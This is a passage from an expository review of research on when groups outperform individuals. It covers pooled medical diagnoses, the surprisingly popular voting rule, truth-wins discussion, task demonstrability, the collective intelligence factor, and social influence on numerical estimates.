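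A much larger study compared groups against an easier benchmark. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,572 cases solved by 2,069 users of the Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx), an online platform where doctors and medical students practise on written cases. Each user ranked possible diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if one of the top three matched the case author's. To combine the lists, the researchers weighted each user's first diagnosis 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on, then added up the weights for each diagnosis.

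A randomly chosen user was right 62.5% of the time, and a pooled group of nine was right 85.6% of the time. Even pairs did 12.5 percentage points better than individuals. This is a large but weak group advantage, because the comparison is with a randomly chosen user rather than the best member. More than a third of the users solved only one case, so the data could hardly have identified a best member.

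Barnett and colleagues also compared groups with specialists working on cases in their own field. The 54 specialists got 66.3% of 166 such cases right. Pairs of doctors or students from outside the field got 77.7%, and groups of nine got 85.5%. This is a meaningful advantage, because a hospital might actually consult such specialists. But the specialists were only slightly more accurate than everyone else, and the study used teaching cases, where the writer has already selected the relevant facts.

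With two options, the jury theorem requires voters to be right more than half the time, because a majority vote is less accurate than its voters when they are usually wrong. That requirement also changes when doctors choose among many diagnoses, because the wrong answers can scatter. If four of nine doctors name the right disease and the other five name five different ones, the right disease gets the most votes. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* pooled ranked diagnoses for 1,333 Human Dx cases in groups of up to ten. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses*, accuracy was 46% for individuals and 76% for groups of ten.

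### Questions that mislead most people

The theorem assumes that accuracy depends only on the voter, but some questions mislead most people. Suppose a test has 80 straightforward questions, which 85% of people answer correctly, and 20 misleading ones, which only 25% do. The average person scores 73%, well above one half. A majority of three scores 78%, and a very large crowd scores 80%, because it gets every straightforward question right and every misleading one wrong. The best size is about nine voters, whose majority scores about 80.5%, so a person who can score 85% alone would do worse by following the vote.

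The people in this example don't influence each other, but their errors still have a correlation of about 0.29 over the whole test because the same questions are hard for everyone. So the effective number of votes can't exceed 3.4, however many people vote.

If people who know the right answer are more confident, a group could do better by following them. Koriat tested this by pairing people who never met and, on each question, taking the answer of whichever person was more confident. Koriat first adjusted the confidence ratings so that habitually confident people would not always win. In the first experiment, 38 people tried to spot which of two displays contained an odd item. The more confident answers were right 69.9% of the time, against 67.8% for the better member of each pair, and the rule beat the better member in 18 of 19 pairs. Koriat had paired people of similar accuracy, which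 probably helped.

A later experiment used line and shape comparisons that deliberately included many misleading items. The table combines the two tasks.

| Whose answer the pair used | Items most people got right | Items most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More confident person | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| Better member | 82.5% | 26.6% |

On the misleading items, the more confident person did even worse than the weaker member, who was right 25.2% of the time. The best strategy there was to follow the less confident person, who was right 31.9% of the time.

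Koriat's explanation is that people answer such questions by sampling clues from a largely shared pool, and feel confident when most of the clues they sample agree. When asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, many people think mostly of reasons to say Sydney, and those who think only of such reasons are the most confident. Confidence therefore indicates how popular an answer is likely to be, and it indicates accuracy only when the popular answer is right. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* reports the same pattern in a wide range of subjects.

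Discussion did not correct the mistakes that most people shared. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, had real pairs answer line-comparison and geography questions separately and then agree on a joint answer. Discussion raised accuracy on items that most people got right and lowered it on items that most got wrong. It also made people more confident in their wrong answers.

Someone who cannot tell which questions are misleading can still reasonably follow the more confident person, provided that most questions are not misleading. According to the British Psychological Society, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig responded to the 2012 results by asking whether any cue could identify the misleading questions in advance.

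### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed such a cue. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The group then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority voted for it.

A standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% vote yes, while the average prediction is that 75% will. The correct answer, "no", is then the surprisingly popular one because it gets 35% of the votes against a predicted 25%.

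The reasoning behind the rule involves two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would if it were not. Nobody knows for sure which world they are in, so each person's prediction of the vote is a mixture of 90% and 65%, and the average prediction must fall between them. The actual vote will therefore be above the average prediction if Philadelphia is the capital and below it if it is not. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that the predictions are useful because they reveal what vote the crowd expected in the world that turned out not to be real.

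This argument holds only if people have a fairly good idea of how others would vote in each world, and if "yes" is more popular in the world where "yes" is true. The second condition usually means that some people have real evidence that others lack. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that disagreement in crowds is usually treated as noise, whereas this method assumes that some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups.

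Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions. According to Risk Frontiers, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, or about 79 errors for every 100 the majority made. On the 290 questions for which people had also rated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The gain depends on which questions are asked, because the rule can only improve on a majority vote where the majority is wrong.

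Surprisingly popular voting also works best with a short list of options. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* that applying it directly to rankings would require far too many predictions from each person. They found that partial votes and a few predictions were enough to beat conventional ways of combining rankings.

Forecasts are a harder test because nobody knows the answer in advance. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked people to predict American football games, the 2018 US midterm elections and basketball games. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with the website FiveThirtyEight's statistical model for comparison.

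| Events and forecasters | Average individual | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 52.8 | 53.9 | 51.4 | 62.0 |
| Same games, students with the best quiz scores | 54.9 | 59.0 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| 110 elections, all participants | 60.8 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 86.4 |
| Same elections, participants with the best quiz scores | 67.0 | 79.6 | 82.7 | 86.4 |
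| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 61.8 | 65.9 | 67.3 | 68.2 |

The rule did worse than a majority vote among ordinary students predicting football, and slightly better among people who knew the subject. Its lead in the knowledgeable groups was equivalent to 2.5 football games, 3.5 elections and 6.5 basketball games, too little to rule out chance. Participants had to demonstrate their knowledge in a quiz, because calling themselves experts did not show that they knew the subject. Among self-described experts on politics, the rule predicted 71.8% of elections correctly, compared with 77.3% for a majority vote.

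For the football games, who voted mattered more than how the votes were combined. Rutchick and colleagues also collected picks from media commentators, who were individually right 62.3% of the time. A simple majority of the commentators was right 65.0% of the time, more often than FiveThirtyEight's model or any method applied to the students' picks.

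## Discussion when the right answer can be shown

A vote counts people's answers but not their reasons. If one of twelve jurors has noticed that the accused was in hospital on the night of the crime, that juror still gets only one vote in a show of hands. In a discussion, the juror can point to the hospital record, and the other eleven may change their minds.

In the pattern psychologists call "truth wins", a group adopts the right answer if even one member has it. The answer must be demonstrable, meaning that other members can recognise it as right once someone shows it to them. If this happens every time, the group's score equals the "at least one member right" score described earlier.

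### One correct member against a wrong majority

Suppose each of n members independently has probability p of solving a problem. If truth wins, the group fails only when everybody fails, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Sometimes one correct member cannot persuade the others without an ally. The group then also fails when exactly one member is right, which has probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For members who are each right 40% of the time, the group's success rates are:

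| How the group decides | 3 members | 5 members |
|---|---|---|
| One correct member is enough | 78% | 92% |
| Two correct members are needed | 35% | 66% |
| Majority vote | 35% | 32% |

Voting makes these groups worse than a single member, while truth wins makes them about twice as good.

On any single problem, a truth-wins group can only tie with its best member, because it is right exactly when somebody in it is right. Over several problems, the group can outscore its best member if different members solve different ones. On a test of ten such problems, the group of three would average 7.8 and its top scorer 5.3.

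In 1986, the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and A. L. Ellis set out the conditions for an answer to be demonstrable. Group members must share a system for judging answers, such as the rules of arithmetic, and have enough information to find the right one. Members who find it need the ability, time and motivation to explain it, and the others must be able to recognise that it is right.

A task can have an official answer without being demonstrable. In the plane-crash exercise described earlier, a student whose ranking matches the expert's has no way to prove it. Meslec and colleagues told some groups to work out who was best and improve on that person's ranking, and told others to agree on every item. Two other sets of groups had to derive one of these rules from a story about ants or bees. Under all four instructions, the average group scored 3.7 to 7.8 points below its best member.

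Groups can fail to choose the right answer even when it can be proved. In a game about bidding for a company, group members who disagreed tended to settle on the median proposal rather than the best one. The groups did better than individuals on a simple version of the game and worse on a harder one.

### Laughlin's puzzles

Laughlin's best-known evidence for a strong group advantage comes from a code-breaking puzzle in which ten letters stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each trial, the solvers propose a sum in letters, learn the answer in letters, guess part of the code, and hear whether they are right. For example, all ten letters must add up to 45, so if the answer to that sum is "DG", D is 4 and G is 5. Someone who would never have thought of adding all ten letters can follow this reasoning at once.

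In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Laughlin's team compared groups of two to five people with equal numbers of people working alone. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals and proposed more complex equations. The comparison was hard for groups to win because each person or group solved only two problems, so the best individual in each set had probably been somewhat lucky. The groups could beat that person even on a single puzzle, probably because each puzzle involves many small deductions and different members can supply different ones.

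Pairs did only as well as two people working separately, according to Scientific American, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. The researchers concluded that three people are enough for problems like these. The British Psychological Society reports that the researchers wanted others to check whether this holds for different kinds of problem.

The group advantage was smaller in an earlier set of experiments, where people had to discover a hidden rule. In a common version, an experimenter lays out playing cards that follow a rule, such as two red cards and then a spade, and players suggest further cards to find out what fits. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared groups of four with sets of four individuals. The groups matched the best individuals at avoiding rules that the evidence had disproved, but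 matched only the second-best at finding the correct rule.

The likely reason is that members can disprove a rule with one card but cannot prove a rule with any number of cards. Several rules may fit every card on the table, so a member who has picked the true one cannot show that it is better than the others.

### Classroom teams and their best students

Michaelsen and colleagues' 1989 study is the most quoted evidence that teams beat their best member. Students took multiple-choice and true/false tests alone, then immediately retook them as teams, and both scores counted towards their grades. Of the 222 teams, 215 (97%) scored higher than their best member, although *Getting Started with Team Learning*, a guide for teachers, gives the figure as 98%. According to the guide, members of established teams argue more freely because they worry less about looking foolish.

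Michaelsen and his colleagues had claimed that the teams they studied showed an "assembly bonus", meaning that a group does better than any member or any combination of its members' individual efforts. The psychologists R. Scott Tindale and James Larson disputed this in *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?* (1992). They used computer simulations and new data to argue that the teams had very probably achieved no such bonus, and that their results were typical of ordinary laboratory groups.

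The dispute is over whether to compare total scores or individual questions. Suppose three students take a ten-question test. Each gets six right, and between them they cover nine of the ten. If their team then gets eight, it beats its best member by two. Yet some member may already have got each of those eight right alone, in which case the team missed a question that a member had answered correctly. When Tindale and Larson analysed results question by question, the groups never reached the level that truth wins would predict.

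Michaelsen and colleagues replied that the simulations were wrong and the new data too limited, and Tindale and Larson stood by their position. Tindale and Larson's objection to the claim of an assembly bonus seems right. But a team that combines what its members separately know still has a strong group advantage, and these teams had one even over members picked in hindsight. The 1989 comparison does not show how much of the gain came from discussion, because the teams saw every question a second time and a simple vote among the members might also have beaten many of the best students.

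Later classroom results look similar. Van Winkle (2017), in *When Is Team Exam Performance a Better Measure of Learning*, says teams usually beat their top member by about 10%, and describes one team of three at a Colorado college that did far better. Over six quizzes, its members averaged 38%, 39% and 65% alone, and 91% together. If their mistakes had been independent, at least one of them would have been right on about 87% of questions. The team may therefore have worked out some answers that none of its members had found alone, although Van Winkle singled it out because it was so unusual.

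### Twenty tasks compared

Laughlin and Michaelsen each chose a type of task that suits groups, while other researchers chose tasks that do not. *The Task Space* investigates what distinguishes the two kinds of task. Hu and colleagues collected 102 tasks from published research. A trained online panel rated them on 23 features, such as whether a task has one best solution and whether people can usefully split it up, and the researchers rated a 24th themselves. They then picked 20 varied tasks and built easy, medium and hard versions of each.

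The experiment had 1,231 participants: 193 people working alone, 134 groups of three and 106 groups of six. Each person or group did a block of five tasks at all three levels. The researchers compared each interacting group with a nominal group of the same size that had done the same version of the task. They divided the interacting group's score by the best score in the nominal group to measure strong advantage, and by a randomly chosen score from the nominal group to measure weak advantage.

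Groups beat a random individual on 19 of the 20 tasks, but beat the best individual on only five. Their results ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better. Some of the groups' losses to the best individual were probably due to luck, since that person was identified only after the results were known.

Groups did better than the best individual at constructing words from a set of letters, and solving anagrams produced one of the largest group advantages. On typing and on assigning students to rooms, groups beat a random individual but not the best one. They had little or no advantage over either at Whac-a-Mole or at judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. Group advantage was also among the smallest on moral dilemmas.

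Older schemes that sort tasks by type do not explain this pattern. One influential scheme classifies both word construction and advertisement writing as generating ideas, yet groups beat the best individual only at word construction. Anyone can check whether a string of letters is an English word, but it is much harder to know whether an advertisement will appeal to people, and groups spent their time arguing about it.

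Hu and colleagues tested this explanation by fitting a statistical model to 15 of the tasks and using it to predict the results on the other five. With all 24 features, the model's typical error in predicting strong advantage was 0.28, on a scale where 1 means the group tied with the best individual. With the older task types, the error was 0.37, no better than ignoring the task.

To see which features mattered, the researchers scrambled them one at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Demonstrable correctness, which combines seven related ratings, mattered most, accounting for about 20% of the model's error for strong advantage and 15% for weak. The amount of creative thinking came second, at just over 10%. Both favoured groups, while uncertainty about whether a solution would work counted against them.

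Hu told Knowledge at Wharton that bringing together different perspectives is very inefficient and can lead to conflict, even though people often expect it to make groups best at ambiguous problems.

The evidence for demonstrability is good but not conclusive. The experiment used only five tasks, which differed in many ways besides demonstrability, and it did not keep the task the same and change only how easily members could check an answer. Some of the groups' success at word construction must also come from having more people look for words, which takes hardly any discussion. Still, the result agrees with Laughlin's experiments and with a review of 21 studies by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, which found that groups perform consistently well only on tasks that have a reliable procedure for reaching an answer and either verifiable solutions or clear options.

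### Whether harder tasks favour groups

Before *The Task Space*, some of the same researchers had proposed that whether a group is worthwhile depends on the complexity of the task. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked people to assign students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and participants tried to maximize the total value while obeying rules about who could live together or next door. A simple version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

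First, 1,200 people did five of these tasks alone. Later, 828 of them returned to do five more, either alone or in groups of three that could talk by text chat. The researchers used the first round to identify in advance the best members the groups would be compared with, whether by score, speed or efficiency.

Groups produced better solutions than a random individual but slightly worse ones than the best scorer. Their relative speed depended on the complexity of the task. On the hardest tasks, groups were as fast as the fastest individuals and more efficient, measured as score divided by time, than every kind of best individual. On simple tasks, they were less efficient than the best individuals.

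The time records help explain why. At every level of complexity, groups that had found their best arrangement spent extra time trying others and then agreeing to stop. This is a process loss, meaning performance that a group loses through coordination or through poor use of what its members know. The loss stayed roughly constant as complexity rose, while the time groups saved in reaching their best arrangement grew. About 14% of the time, groups also failed to submit the best arrangement they had found, compared with 6% for the best scorers. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest saving the best version automatically and letting a leader end the task.

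The efficiency result refers to elapsed time. A group of three that takes as long as one person uses three times the labour, so using a group is well justified when a deadline is close but hard to justify when the work is paid by the hour.

Hu and colleagues repeated the room task and again found that the groups' advantage over a random individual grew with complexity. But in Whac-a-Mole the advantage shrank as the game got harder, and the other tasks showed no common pattern. *Collaborative Problem Solving in Mixed Reality* (2024), a study of people analysing network diagrams through headsets, found that making problems harder was generally not enough to change how groups compared with pooled individuals. Complexity probably favours groups when members can divide the extra work, but it is not a general guide to when to use a group.

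### A general factor of collective intelligence

Some groups might be good at every kind of task. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave 40 groups of three a set of tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgments, then repeated the study with 152 groups of two to five.

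Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.28 in the first study. A single factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. That share is less impressive than it sounds, because five unrelated tasks would give at least 20%, and five tasks that all correlate at 0.28 would give 42%. But c also predicted how well groups later played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52.

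The most famous finding was that c was only weakly related to the members' intelligence. Across both studies, it correlated at 0.15 with their average intelligence and 0.19 with the top scorer's. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and in groups whose members took more equal turns speaking. It was also higher in groups with more women, mostly because women did better on the emotion-reading test.

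Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined the evidence and argued that it did not yet establish a general factor. In all such data, a few groups that hardly try at anything can make scores on different tasks correlate without any difference in ability. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, disputed the criticism. Online groups have also given contrary results, judging by the title of LSE Business Review's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017).

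The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for the factor. How members worked together predicted c best, but individual skill came second, ahead of the make-up of the group, which weakens the claim that members' ability hardly matters. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), by Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, reanalysed the same 22 studies and found that a model with memory, attention and reasoning as components under the general factor fitted better than the alternatives. Some groups are probably better than others across many tasks, though researchers close to the original work produced both analyses.

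Even if c is real, it only compares groups with other groups. A group could score highest of all 40 on every task and still do worse than its best member on each one. The factor may therefore help someone choose between teams, but it isn't evidence that a team will do better than an expert.

### Does diversity trump ability?

People often cite a mathematical result, published by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page in 2004, to support a bolder claim: that a varied group will beat a group of the best individuals. In their model, a problem has a finite list of solutions, each with a value that everyone agrees on, and one of them is best. A solver starts from some solution and improves it until they get stuck. In a group, the next member starts where the last one stopped, and the group finishes when nobody can improve the solution further.

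Here is a small example with four solutions, worth 0, 60, 80 and 100, and two types of solver:

| Starting value | X alone reaches | Y alone reaches | X and Y together reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 90 | 65 | 100 |

In a very large pool split evenly between the two types, the ten best individuals are all Xs. They all get stuck in the same places, so as a group they still average 90. Ten people drawn at random almost always include both types, so they average 99.96. The result depends on group size, because random pairs are often the same type and average only 88.75, less than a single X.

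Hong and Page's theorem generalises this. It shows that a large enough random group, drawn from a large enough pool, will outperform an equally large group of the pool's top individuals. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that one type of solver is better on average than every other, and that every solution short of the best can be improved by at least one type of solver. In Hong and Page's simulations, solvers searched a ring of 2,000 random values using different step lengths, and random groups tended to do slightly better than groups of the best performers.

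The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the result in 2014 in *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Thompson found a gap in the theorem and argued that, although a small extra assumption repairs it, the repaired version is trivial. The assumptions guarantee that a group with every type of solver reaches the best solution, while the "best" group consists of copies of one solver who sometimes fails. Thompson also argued that the random groups in the simulations succeeded because of their randomness rather than their diversity.

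The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that the diversity of the random groups did explain their success in the simulations. That defence is plausible, but it does not answer the first criticism. The theorem is correct once repaired, and it usefully shows that ten people who all get stuck in the same places do no better than one. It cannot show that real experts are so alike, or that real random groups always contain someone who can make the next improvement.

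The model also includes the assumption that truth wins. Everyone in it immediately agrees that a solution worth 100 is better than one worth 80, so the relay never loses an improvement through argument or doubt. A group writing advertisements can lose improvements this way, because its members may disagree about which version is better.

The simulation results also depend on the problem. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues reran the simulations in 2019 with less random values, so that neighbouring solutions tended to be similarly good. On these smoother rings, unlike the original random ones, solvers who did well on one problem had an advantage on the next, and groups of the best performers could beat groups of randomly chosen solvers.

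## Discussion when nobody can show the right answer

Two radiologists may disagree about whether a faint shadow on a scan is a tumour, and neither can prove their view on the spot. "Truth wins" cannot work in such cases, but talking may still help. The radiologists can tell each other how sure they are, compare their estimates of the risk, and mention facts about the patient that the other doesn't know.

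### Sharing confidence

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied pairs of people who looked for a faint visual signal. On each trial, both people saw the same two displays, each for less than a tenth of a second. One display contained a patch with slightly stronger contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose which display it was in. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer.

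The researchers measured how sensitive each person was to small differences in contrast, and calculated the same measure for each pair's joint answers. They then compared the results with four models of what the members might be telling each other. If the two members' sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the models predict these sensitivities for the pair:

| What the pair uses | Predicted sensitivity | Members at 1.0 and 1.0 | Members at 1.0 and 0.7 | Members at 1.0 and 0.4 |
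|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, with a coin toss to settle disagreements | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Answers, plus knowledge of who is usually right | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answers and confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Everything each member saw, and how reliable it was | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.08 |

In the third model, weighted confidence sharing, the pair adds its members' confidences, counting confidence in one display as positive and in the other as negative. Suppose the true difference in contrast is c and a person's impressions of it scatter around c with standard deviation σ. Confidence is the strength of the impression divided by σ, so it averages c/σ and has a standard deviation of 1. The pair's sum averages c/σ₁ + c/σ₂ and has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of independent errors add. A person's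 sensitivity s is proportional to 1/σ, so the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

The pair's sensitivity is higher than the better member's only if the weaker member's is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better member's. Below that, the pair does worse than the better member would alone, even if both report their confidence honestly and accurately, because the rule gives equal weight to equal confidence. When a poor observer is very sure and a good one is not, the poor observer's impression is probably mostly noise, since a real difference large enough to make the poor observer sure would have been obvious to the good one too.

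Bahrami and colleagues ran four experiments:

| What the pairs could do | Number of pairs | Result against the better member |
|---|---|---|
| Talk, then learn the right answer | 15 | Pairs did better |
| The same, but with noise secretly added to one member's display on some trials | 11 | No reliable difference on those trials |
| Exchange answers but not talk, then learn the right answer | 14 | No difference |
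| Talk, but never learn the right answer | 11 | Pairs did better |

A strong group advantage therefore required talking but not feedback. In the second experiment, when one member's sensitivity was less than 40% of the other's, the pair usually did worse than its better member. Of the four models, only the confidence-sharing model fitted all the results.

The second experiment was somewhat artificial, because the noise changed from trial to trial and nobody told the participants. If one member of a pair were consistently better, the pair might learn from feedback to follow that member, which would at least keep it from doing worse than that member alone.

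People who talk may also do more than compare how sure they are. Koriat's pairs, described earlier, got a similar benefit without meeting, because the researcher took the more confident person's answer. *Does interaction matter?* compared that rule with discussion. The two were equally accurate when the partners were about equally reliable, but discussion was more accurate when one partner was more reliable than the other. The paper concludes that partners judge how far to trust each other's confidence, which the rule can't do.

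*How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reviews research on confidence matching, in which two partners come to express similar confidence. Matching is harmless when the partners are equally good at the task, but otherwise the weaker partner sounds as sure as the stronger one and gets too much say.

### Does the similarity condition hold elsewhere?

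Yavuz, Sayahpour and colleagues (2025) later studied smell, which people find hard to put into words. In *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception despite individual differences and verbal limits*, they gave people two clinical tests, one on telling smells apart and one on naming them from a list. Weeks later, 20 pairs took the tests again, answering first privately and then jointly.

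On both tests, the pairs beat the average of their two members but did not reliably beat the better member. The researchers then asked whether pairs gained more when their members had similar ability. They measured similarity as the weaker member's score divided by the better member's, and gain as the pair's score divided by the better member's.

| Test | Similarity measured weeks earlier | Similarity measured on the same day |
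|---|---|---|
| Telling smells apart | Predicted the gain | Borderline |
| Naming smells | Did not predict the gain | Predicted the gain |

The earlier scores provide the fairer test. With same-day scores, the ratios for similarity and gain both have the better member's score in the denominator, so a lucky high score makes the pair look less similar and its gain look smaller. That would produce a correlation even if similarity had no effect. With the earlier scores, the condition held for telling smells apart but not for naming them.

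The study also gives little support to the idea that similar partners are better at settling disagreements. They disagreed less often, but when exactly one partner was right, similar pairs were no more likely than dissimilar ones to choose that partner's answer. Pairs overall chose it 72% of the time when telling smells apart and 64% when naming them. When both partners started out wrong, they almost never found the right answer. (With 20 pairs and about five disagreements per pair on each test, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.)

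Other experiments also had mixed results. Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues (2024), in *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making*, had groups of two to four people choose one of four targets by moving their fingers across a shared touchscreen, without speaking or seeing each other's faces. More confident people had more influence. The groups were more accurate than their average member but less accurate than their best one, although 11 of the 44 groups beat their best member. The similarity of a group's members did not predict whether it would.

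Similarity can also matter when people share no information. In *Performance similarities predict collective benefits in dyadic and triadic joint visual search* (Wahn, Czeszumski and König, 2018), two people searched a screen for a target without communicating, and the first response counted for both. When a target was present, the better member working alone took 24% longer than the pair. Pairs gained more if their members had similar speeds, because a much slower partner rarely responds first. So a link between similarity and gain isn't enough to show that people are sharing confidence.

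The condition seems well supported for the visual task, where Bahrami and colleagues experimentally changed the members' relative abilities. It is a reasonable default for other tasks, and it agrees with the findings on pooled medical diagnoses, but the 41% threshold probably shouldn't be applied outside the visual task.

### Seeing other people's estimates

When the answer is a number, people can influence each other without discussion. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, answered each question five times, and were paid for accuracy. Between answers, they saw their group's average estimate, all 12 estimates, or nothing.

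Some guesses were far too high, so the ordinary mean was a poor summary. For Switzerland's population density, the true figure was 184 people per square kilometre, the median guess was 130 and the mean was 2,644. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the guesses and converting the result back. For this question it was 132.

When students saw other people's answers, their own answers became more similar, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, and the students became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that even mild social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds.

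That conclusion is only partly right. By the identity given earlier, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the spread. If the spread shrinks and the error of the average stays the same, the members' average squared error must have fallen by the same amount. So seeing the other answers made the typical student more accurate and left the group's average no worse. But anyone who takes close agreement as a sign of accuracy could be misled, because in these groups the agreement came largely from people copying each other.

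In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) ran a similar experiment but let people explain their reasoning. Groups of eight to ten students chatted online for 90 seconds between a first and a second estimate. Individual estimates became significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. The typical error for the population of London fell from 4.8 million to about 2.2 million. Students who answered twice on their own did not improve on any question. These figures measure individual accuracy, which can improve without any change in the group's average.

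### When influence improves the average

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 110, 150 and 190, averaging 150. If they all see the average and move halfway towards it, their guesses become 130, 150 and 170, but the average stays at 150. If the person who said 110 doesn't move, the average falls to about 143, and if only the person who said 190 doesn't move, it rises to about 157. Influence changes the average only when some people move more than others, and it helps if the more accurate people move less.

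In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked participants to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar. Participants then revised their answers twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. When two people were equally far from their neighbours' average, the one with the larger error tended to make the larger revision.

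The experiment put people in groups of 40 and varied who saw whose answers. In decentralised networks, each person saw the answers of four others. In centralised networks, one person saw everyone's answers, and the rest saw only that person's. The table gives the error of the group's average, in standard deviations of the first estimates.

| Network | Before influence | After influence |
|---|---|---|
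| No connections | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Everyone connected to four others | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One central person, who started on the truth's side of the average | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| One central person, who started on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The decentralised groups improved in 12 of 13 trials, but only modestly. A central person had a much larger effect and could make the group either more or less accurate. That person did not need to be especially accurate to help. If the truth is 100 and the group's average is 150, a central person who says 40 is less accurate than the group but still pulls the average down toward 100.

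Becker and colleagues found almost no relation between a person's accuracy on one type of question and on another (the correlations were about 0.04 and 0.03), so accuracy on one type would be little help in choosing a reliable person to put in the centre of a group for another. The decentralised groups' advantage was also weak. On an average question, 35% of people's first estimates were closer to the truth than the average of their group's first estimates.

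Becker and colleagues' findings conflict less with those of Lorenz and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. In both experiments, the spread of answers shrank a lot and the error of the average changed little. Lorenz and colleagues had only 24 sets of group answers in each condition, so they could easily have missed an improvement as small as the one from 0.70 to 0.62. Error did fall slightly in their experiment, especially among students who saw the group's average.

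The effect of social influence also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) argued from a mathematical model that influence can't be judged good or bad without knowing how accurate and how varied the crowd is to begin with. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tested a similar idea by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 people, including those by the teams of Lorenz, Becker and Gürçay. Groups did better with equal influence among members when the first estimates formed roughly a bell curve, and with unequal influence when a few estimates were extremely high.

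The question about Switzerland's population density shows why. A few wild guesses pulled the mean up to 2,644, while half the students said 130 or less. A central person picked at random would probably have given a low figure and drawn the group down towards the true value of 184. This supports unequal influence only if the group uses the ordinary mean. The median or the geometric mean would limit the effect of the wild guesses without giving anyone extra influence.

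In unstructured conversation, some members tend to become central because they talk more or persuade better. The Delphi method, developed in the 1950s, is designed to prevent this. Members give estimates and reasons anonymously, a moderator shares them with the group, and everyone revises their estimates. According to Gürçay and colleagues, past studies have mostly found the method more accurate than independent estimates or ordinary discussion.

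### Averaging several small discussions

Holding several separate discussions also limits the damage one persuasive person can do. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues did this with a live audience of more than 5,000 people in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017). Working alone, people first answered general-knowledge questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five, briefly discussed some of the questions and tried to agree on an answer to each. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual first answers.

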